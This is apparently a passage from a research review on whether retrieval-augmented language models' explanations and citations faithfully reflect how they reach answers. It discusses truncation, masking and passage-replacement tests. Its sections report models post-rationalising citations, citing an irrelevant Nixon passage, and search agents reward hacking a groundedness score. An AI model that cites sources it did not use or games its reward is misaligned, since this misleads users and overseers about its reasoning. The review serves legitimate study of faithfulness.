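| Source of the answer | Passages | No explanation | Sentence 1 | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 1–3 |
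|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Kept | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Memory | Masked | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Memory | Replaced | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Direct reading | Kept | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Direct reading | Masked | ? | ? | 27 | 27 |
| Direct reading | Replaced | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Explanation | Kept | ? | ? | 27 | 27 |
| Explanation | Masked | ? | ? | 27 | 27 |
| Explanation | Replaced | ? | ? | 27 | 27 |

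Replacing the passages with versions that give a different date distinguishes a model that remembers the answer, one that reads the passages, and one that relies on its explanation. Keeping the original passages doesn't separate the model that remembers from the one that reads, since both give the same results. Masking the passages makes the model that reads give the same results as the one that relies on its explanation, because the explanation contains both dates by the end of its second sentence. When the replacement changes 1958 to 1964, the model that reads uses 1964 even if its explanation contains 1958, while the model that relies on its explanation still uses 1958.

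Real models will mix these patterns. One might answer 27 from memory when the passages are absent but 33 when they support 33, so its success in the masked condition doesn't mean it ignores the documents. With the original passages, which agree with its memory, the forced answers can't show which source it used. Another model might answer 33 until the second sentence of its reasoning and 27 afterwards, which suggests that it follows the passages at first and then its own text.

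The replaced condition isn't enough on its own, because a conflict between the text and the passage may change how the model behaves, and only the kept condition matches normal use.

### Separating the two routes from passage to answer

The replays in the example reuse an explanation based on the original passages. A researcher can also let the model write a new explanation with the replaced passages, as Shen and colleagues did with wrong keys. The researcher can then measure how much the passages influence the answer directly and how much through the explanation. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this kind of analysis, known as causal mediation, to chains of thought.

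Adapted to retrieval, let *D* be the original passages and *C* the explanation written with them, and let *D*′ and *C*′ be the replaced passages and their explanation. *Y* is the probability of the original answer:

direct effect = *Y*(*D*, *C*) − *Y*(*D*′, *C*)

indirect effect = *Y*(*D*, *C*) − *Y*(*D*, *C*′)

In the bridge example, both effects are near zero for the model that uses memory. The model that reads the documents has a direct effect near one and an indirect effect near zero, while the model that relies on its explanation has a direct effect near zero and an indirect effect near one. Explanations should stop before they state an answer, since Garcia found that small models often copy a stated answer, and the indirect effect may then measure only copying.

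An indirect effect can be large even if the explanation never mentions its source. Zaman and Srivastava applied mediation analysis to planted hints and found that chains of thought carried part of a hint's effect to the answer even when they never mentioned the hint. Similarly, a passage could influence an answer through an explanation that never cites it.

### Writing the replacement passages

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper about storing documents in add-ons to a model's weights, describes two ways to build replacements. The first makes two copies of a passage that differ in a single fact, with an invented value in each. The model can't recall either value from memory, so this cleanly tests whether it uses the passage. The second changes a fact the model already gets right without the passage, such as the location of a landmark, and counts how often the model gives the edited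 location and how often it gives the real one. This makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, as the design above requires.

How well a document is written can determine whether a model follows it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In the 2021 study, researchers swapped names in a passage, and models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In the 2024 study, the passages were fluent arguments for the false answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, though the models had also changed in those three years. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that, in tasks requiring remembered knowledge, models relied more on memory when a conflicting passage was less plausible. A clumsy replacement passage will therefore make a model look as if it ignores documents in general.

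Changing one fact can also leave a passage inconsistent. If a passage says that nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties, all three numbers have to change together. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) uses rules for such links to replace all the names and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions. An AI agent drafted the material, but human reviewers corrected almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about two hours per document.

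All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions of the articles when a question required reasoning about the replaced details, but they seldom gave the answer that was right for the real article. Familiar content seems to help a model work with a passage even when the model doesn't recall the answer. Lower accuracy on the fictitious versions is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on memory, and giving the real article's answer is much stronger evidence.

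When a question draws on several passages, masking them one at a time can make each look unnecessary. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed two supporting passages separately and then together, and removing both did far more harm than removing either. For replacements, *CRiT-QA* (2026) keeps the question and rewrites the whole chain of supporting facts, which avoids leaving half of the old evidence in place. With a search agent, which retrieves repeatedly, a researcher can delete a document at one step and replay the run from there, as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does.

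### Where masking can mislead

If the truncated explanation quotes a passage, the model can still read that passage after the documents are masked. In the bridge example, both dates are back in the prompt after two sentences of the explanation. Researchers should therefore mark where each explanation first quotes or paraphrases the evidence and report the results before and after that point separately. They could also delete the quotations, much as Wang and Wei deleted sentences that declared an answer, but a RAG explanation may contain little else. A correct masked answer after the quotation shows that the explanation is sufficient without the documents, but not that the model relied on the explanation when it had them.

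Masking the documents also gives the model a different prompt from the one it had when it wrote the explanation. An explanation that refers to "the second passage" makes little sense in a prompt without passages, and the model may discount it. Macar and colleagues found a related effect when they inserted sentences into chains of thought in a fictional blackmail scenario. Sentences the same model had written in other contexts left the nearby reasoning unchanged 28% of the time, compared with 11% for sentences it generated in place. If out-of-place prefixes lose influence in the same way, the masked condition will underestimate how much the text contributes. Substituting passages from an unrelated question preserves the format, but the model may then reply that the passages don't contain the answer.

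Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can block attention from the answer to the passages instead of rewriting the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses this kind of attention mask, which hides the prompt from the answer but not from the chain of thought. The model therefore still uses the passages when it computes its internal representation of the explanation, and that representation may contain information that the words don't. Replaying the text in a new prompt tests only the words, which are what a reader sees.

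The kept condition also has a weakness, because models can become worse at reading their prompt after reasoning. *RecaLLM* (2026) had models look up values in a list, either straight away or after solving a maths problem that determined which entry to find. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right value 80.6% of the time when it looked it up directly, but only 40.7% of the time after reasoning, even when the researchers inserted the label of the correct entry into its text. A model may therefore find an answer at the empty prefix but miss it at a late checkpoint, even though the same passage is still in the prompt.

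## Whether explanations based on retrieved documents are faithful

A brief search of preprints found no study that ran a truncation test with retrieved passages on HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles), on the biomedical sets PubMedQA and BioASQ, or on legal questions. The search did not cover medical or legal journals, so such a study may exist. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut explanations short on questions like those in HotpotQA, but their model answered without retrieved passages.

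The other evidence is indirect, and none of the experiments below involves cutting an explanation short. Some researchers have changed the documents to see whether the answer or its citations change, while others have checked whether the explanation agrees with the documents.

### What written reasoning adds when the passages are in the prompt

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the empty prefix. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions that each need facts from more than one document, along with the relevant documents mixed with distractors. In one format the model wrote only an answer, and in another it wrote its reasoning first. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model for each format. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched an accepted one.

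| Question set | Answer only, before training | Reasoning first, before training | Answer only, after training | Reasoning first, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 31.4% | 38.4% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| HotpotQA | 53.4% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.0% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 75.6% |

Before training, the model was 82% to 89% as accurate without written reasoning as with it. The reasoning must have changed the answer on at least 7% to 10% of the questions, and probably on more.

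After training, the benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the question set. The copy that reasoned scored 15 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the copy that only gave answers did slightly better on MuSiQue. MuSiQue is the hardest of the three sets, so again difficulty alone doesn't predict how much a model needs its written reasoning. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one before training, because it involves two different copies of the model.

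These figures don't show whether the answers came from memory or from the passages. In a control run by Jain and Vedam, Qwen-3 8B answered 58% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with retrieved passages and 22% without any. Together, the two experiments suggest that a small model can answer about a fifth of HotpotQA questions from memory, that reading the passages accounts for most of its other correct answers, and that written reasoning adds a few more. This is only a rough estimate, because the models differ and Jain and Vedam also counted near matches as correct.

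If the estimate is about right, a truncation test on HotpotQA would produce a high match rate from the start as long as the passages stayed in the prompt. Masking the passages would sharply lower the match rate at the early checkpoints.

### Citations attached to an answer

When a RAG system cites a document, a reader will usually assume that the answer came from it. Most evaluations check only whether the document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

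- The document was among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document influenced the claim.

If a model wrote from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looked for a document that agrees, it would meet only the first two conditions. Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalisation.

They looked for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and included five passages in each prompt. Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant and chooses which to cite. It then writes an answer without citations, and writes it again with citations. Adding citations to an answer already written resembles post-hoc reasoning, but the passages are in the prompt throughout, so the model may well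 have based its answer on them.

Even before the main experiment, there were signs that the model's answers were only loosely connected to the documents it selected. In 522 of 1,430 answers, the model left out some of the documents it had selected to cite, and in 12 it cited documents it had not selected.

In the main experiment, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation and appended it to a different document. For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model had answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, put that passage in the prompt with the original five, and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage too.

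They did this with three kinds of document and kept only the cases in which the new answer still contained the phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases kept | Cases in which the model cited it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Already cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 | 55% |

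In one condition, the model cited 57% of the altered documents. This is the basis for the abstract's statement that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and Jain and Vedam repeat the figure. But the experiment does not provide an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The 12% is the easiest result to interpret because the random documents had nothing to do with the question and were not in the original prompt, so the model had no other reason to cite them. The documents in the other two conditions were about the right subject and may already have partly supported the claim. The model might also have cited some of them on a second attempt even if they were unaltered. Asking again with the original documents would have shown how often that happens.

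The model had given the same answer before the Nixon passage was in the prompt, so it didn't need that passage. The most likely explanation for the new citation is that the model matched words in its answer to words in the passage. This suggests rationalisation, because a citation chosen that way misrepresents where the answer came from.

This doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, since it could have taken the phrase from one of the original passages and then cited every document that contained it. A control experiment gives some support to this second explanation. Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and gave it that document alone. The phrase reappeared in only 14% to 21% of the new answers, compared with 30% to 41% when the model had all the documents it had originally cited for the phrase. If the model had been answering from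 memory, the phrase should have reappeared about as often with either set of documents.

However, the control is hard to interpret. Most of the new answers did not contain the phrase even with the original sources, perhaps because the wording varied. The altered document also contained the phrase, which may have prompted the model to use it. A model trained to answer from documents may also not use memorized information when the only document is irrelevant. A baseline for memory would have helped.

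The experiment also does not demonstrate the case that worries Wallat and colleagues most, a citation that is correct but unfaithful. The Nixon passage does not support the claim about *Rocky*, so an ordinary citation check would catch the error. Detecting a correct but unfaithful citation requires changing the relevant fact in the cited document and checking whether the answer or the choice of evidence changes. Wallat and colleagues list this as a necessary condition for faithfulness but leave the test to future work, because they think it would require a better understanding of the model's internal decisions.

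They also suggest that models should be able to cite "model memory" as a source. At present, a model that must cite something has no accurate source to cite when it answers from memory.

### Removing a passage that the model used

Jain and Vedam developed CUE-R, a method that alters one retrieved passage at a time. The model received five passages and had to give an answer, its confidence, a list of the passages it had used and a brief rationale. Jain and Vedam chose one passage and asked the same question again with that passage removed, replaced by one that did not support the answer, or included twice. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model had listed as used and that the dataset lists as necessary. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

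| Model and questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 from HotpotQA | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54% | 39% | 37% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, 100 from HotpotQA | 69% | 48% | 49% | 67% |

In one example, Qwen-3 8B's answer clearly depended on a passage about Brown County. Asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, the model correctly answered 9,984, with a confidence of 0.9. After Jain and Vedam removed the passage, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

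On HotpotQA, removing a single passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy most of the way to the 22% it scored with no passages. GPT-5.2 kept about 70% of its original accuracy, so it could often answer correctly without the missing passage. Its list of sources could still be accurate, because two passages may contain the same fact, or the model may have taken a fact from the passage that it could also have recalled from memory.

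This is the best evidence that answers in a RAG system depend on the documents. It is weaker evidence that models correctly report which documents they used, because Jain and Vedam did not compare the passages that a model named with the ones it left out. Even if a model listed its sources at random, removing a passage that the question requires would lower its accuracy. A better test would also remove an unnamed passage from the same prompt. If this changed the answer as often as removing a named passage did, the list would give no information about which passages the model used.

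The results also understate how often the answers changed, because they count only correct answers. When Jain and Vedam replaced a passage in a question about the birth year of a manga illustrator, the model's answer went from 1970 to 1968 and its confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Both answers were wrong, so this change does not appear in the table.

To capture such changes, they calculated a score that they call trace divergence:

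*D* = 0.5 × *d* + 0.3 × *a* + 0.2 × |*c* − *c*′|

where *d* measures how much the list of used passages changed (0 if it stayed the same and 1 if the two lists have nothing in common), *a* is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if not, and *c* and *c*′ are the model's confidence before and after. For the fishing lake, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.98.

On HotpotQA, removing a passage gave Qwen-3 8B an average *D* score of 0.63. Part of that score is automatic, because a model can't list a passage that is no longer there. If it originally named two passages and now names only the remaining one, *D* is 0.25 even if its answer and confidence are the same. If it originally named only the removed passage, *D* is at least 0.5. The formula also doesn't include the written rationale, so a high score doesn't mean the model's reasoning changed.

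Jain and Vedam also removed two supporting passages from each of 51 HotpotQA questions, separately and together. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how much their words overlapped with those of the correct answer. The score fell by an average of 0.21 without one passage, 0.19 without the other and 0.49 without both. On a given question, however, removing both passages lowered the score by only 0.05 more on average than the worse of the two single removals. Most of the drop on a question therefore came from losing one particular passage, and which one mattered varied from question to question. The overall averages hide this and wrongly suggest that the passages could usually stand in for each other.

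In 7 of the 51 questions, however, the model did well when either passage was removed alone but failed when both were removed. One of these questions was about a series of books, and either of two articles was enough to identify the series. A test that removed only one article would have made a citation to it look unfaithful.

### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

The replacement passages in CUE-R were irrelevant and did not support a different answer, so the experiment shows what happens when evidence disappears, but not which source a model follows when a passage contradicts its memory. In a separate run on about 99 questions, Jain and Vedam found the same accuracy, 35.4%, whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage.

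*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts studies that measured how often a model's answer followed a passage that conflicted with what the model remembered. Those rates don't show whether a reader could learn from the model's explanation that it had ignored the passage or set aside something it remembered.

Experiments with planted answers give some reason for doubt, since the explanations that Richards and colleagues read rarely mentioned the user's guess. But models are usually instructed to cite retrieved passages, so their explanations might omit passages much less often than guesses. This would be easy to measure by counting how many explanations mention the conflict when the replacement passage changed the answer.

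### Search agents that write down their thoughts

A search agent repeatedly writes thoughts, queries a search engine and reads the results until it gives an answer. Developers often train such agents with a reward that depends only on the final answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) scored these agents on whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether each thought uses the text it has just retrieved, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought.

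They then added some of these scores to the reward. They started with Search-R1, an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

| What the reward covered | Correct answers | Thoughts that use the retrieved text | Answers stated in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers and the required format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
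| Correct answers and use of the retrieved text | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Correct answers and stating the answer in the last thought | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| All except the format | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The introduction reports gains of about 14% and 7.7% from the combined rewards. These are relative increases, equal to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues did not reward queries for following from the preceding thought, because they already did so about 85% of the time.

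The agent trained to follow a format provides the clearest evidence against reading thoughts as explanations. It was as accurate as the original agent, but its last thought rarely contained the answer. On Natural Questions, it was right 49% of the time, but its last thought stated its answer only 5% of the time, so on at least 44% of the questions it gave a correct answer that its last thought did not contain. Zhou and colleagues read some of its output and found that it often responded to a set of documents by writing only that it needed to find the information. It kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

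The agent must have found those answers in the documents, in earlier thoughts or in its memory. Its last thought gives almost no indication of which, but it contains no false reason either, so the explanation is incomplete rather than a rationalisation.

A low score is therefore informative, because a thought that mentions neither the evidence nor the answer cannot fully explain the answer. A high score is much less informative, because an agent that remembers the answer can pass both checks by writing a thought that summarises the retrieved text and ends with that answer. The score for using the retrieved text measures groundedness, and the score for the final answer measures agreement between two pieces of text. These comparisons did not involve changing a document or a thought to see whether the answer would change.

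The gains from training are also hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues evaluated the agents with the same scores they had used as rewards. The check on the last thought tests whether it contains the words of the answer, so an agent can pass by stating the answer just before giving it. But the agent that wasn't rewarded for passing this check improved just as much on it, which suggests that the gain was not entirely a response to that reward.

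Zhou and colleagues scored the use of retrieved text with a 14-billion-parameter model they had trained to imitate a larger model's judgments. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. When they used this score as a reward from the start of training, it rose to 76.6%, higher than in any row of the table, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which agents learn to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, and they avoid it by introducing the reward later.

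The gains in accuracy and in the use of evidence also came on different datasets. With the reward for using retrieved text, the score for use of evidence rose from 76% to 93% on Natural Questions, while accuracy barely changed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 4 points and the score stayed at about 35%. If the agent had become more accurate because its thoughts made better use of what it read, both should have risen on the same questions.

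### Training models to write explanations that others can check

Liu and colleagues studied how a model writes its response once the retrieved documents are fixed. Their method, CRAFT, makes the model write a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning with citations, and an answer. The list comes before the reasoning, whereas Command R+ adds its citations at the end. This order makes it harder for a model to finish an argument and then search for sources, but the model can still rationalise by choosing documents to fit an answer it has already reached.

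Another language model judges whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims that those documents support, and leads to the answer. It then gives an overall verdict. Liu and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of explanations that pass. They state that this measures consistency and support from the documents, not how the model computed its answer. In the terms used here, it combines groundedness with logical consistency.

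Training raised the pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter model considerably:

| Question set | Before training | Trained without the judge's reward | Trained with the judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 58.5% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 83.3% | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.9% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

Almost all of this gain came from simpler rewards for a correct answer, the correct list of documents and the required format. Rewarding the model for the judge's approval added only about 2 points. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to please the judge, since the pass rate rose nearly as much when the judge wasn't used in training. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of rewarding faithfulness itself. A model that finds the right documents and answers correctly will tend to write explanations that pass.

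The pass rate depends on how much the judge has to check. Before training, the model's pass rate on MuSiQue was 58.5% with the full format but 76.5% when it wrote only its reasoning and answer, because the judge had fewer links to inspect. This score therefore can't be used to compare two systems with different formats.

Explanations can also pass when the answer is wrong. After training, 83.9% of the explanations on MuSiQue passed, but only 53.1% of the answers exactly matched an accepted answer. So at least 30.8% of the explanations passed without an exact match, although some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently.

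Two annotators checked 500 of the MuSiQue explanations and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average. But the judge passed 25 of the 108 explanations in which the annotators found claims that the cited documents did not support. Both the annotators and the judge could see only the text.

Such checks are still useful because RAG systems often stray from their sources. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested explanations from six models that answered programming questions from Stack Overflow using a textbook as their source. Every model's median adherence to the textbook was below 50%. The paper proposes that the system first work out what background a non-expert needs, then retrieve textbook passages for each point.

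If a model answers a programming question mostly from memory, an explanation that also comes from memory may describe its reasoning better than one that closely follows a retrieved textbook. Pushing the model to cite the textbook for every sentence would make the explanation more grounded but could make it less faithful.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

The experiments that changed documents deserve more weight than the scores that compare texts, because a model can write a consistent explanation however it reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues ran one such experiment, and Jain and Vedam ran another. One found citations to documents that contributed nothing to the answer, and the other found that answers depend heavily on documents. These findings can both be true, because a model can take its answer from one passage and cite three. Command R+ cited an average of three of its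 five passages for each statement, and it added the Nixon passage to two citations that may have been sound.

Together, the two experiments suggest that documents often do determine the answer, but that the list of citations is a poor guide to which ones did. The data are limited, however. Wallat and colleagues tested only a compressed version of one model, on questions that mostly ask for one fact, and Jain and Vedam used at most 200 questions in each setting.

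Neither experiment examined whether the written reasoning carries information from the passages to the answer. Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning, but only by comparing it with the documents and the answer. Their trained models would be good subjects for the test with replaced passages. If replaying the old explanation with a changed document produced the old answer more often after training than before, training would have made the answer depend more on the explanation. If the rate stayed the same, training would have improved only the explanation's text.
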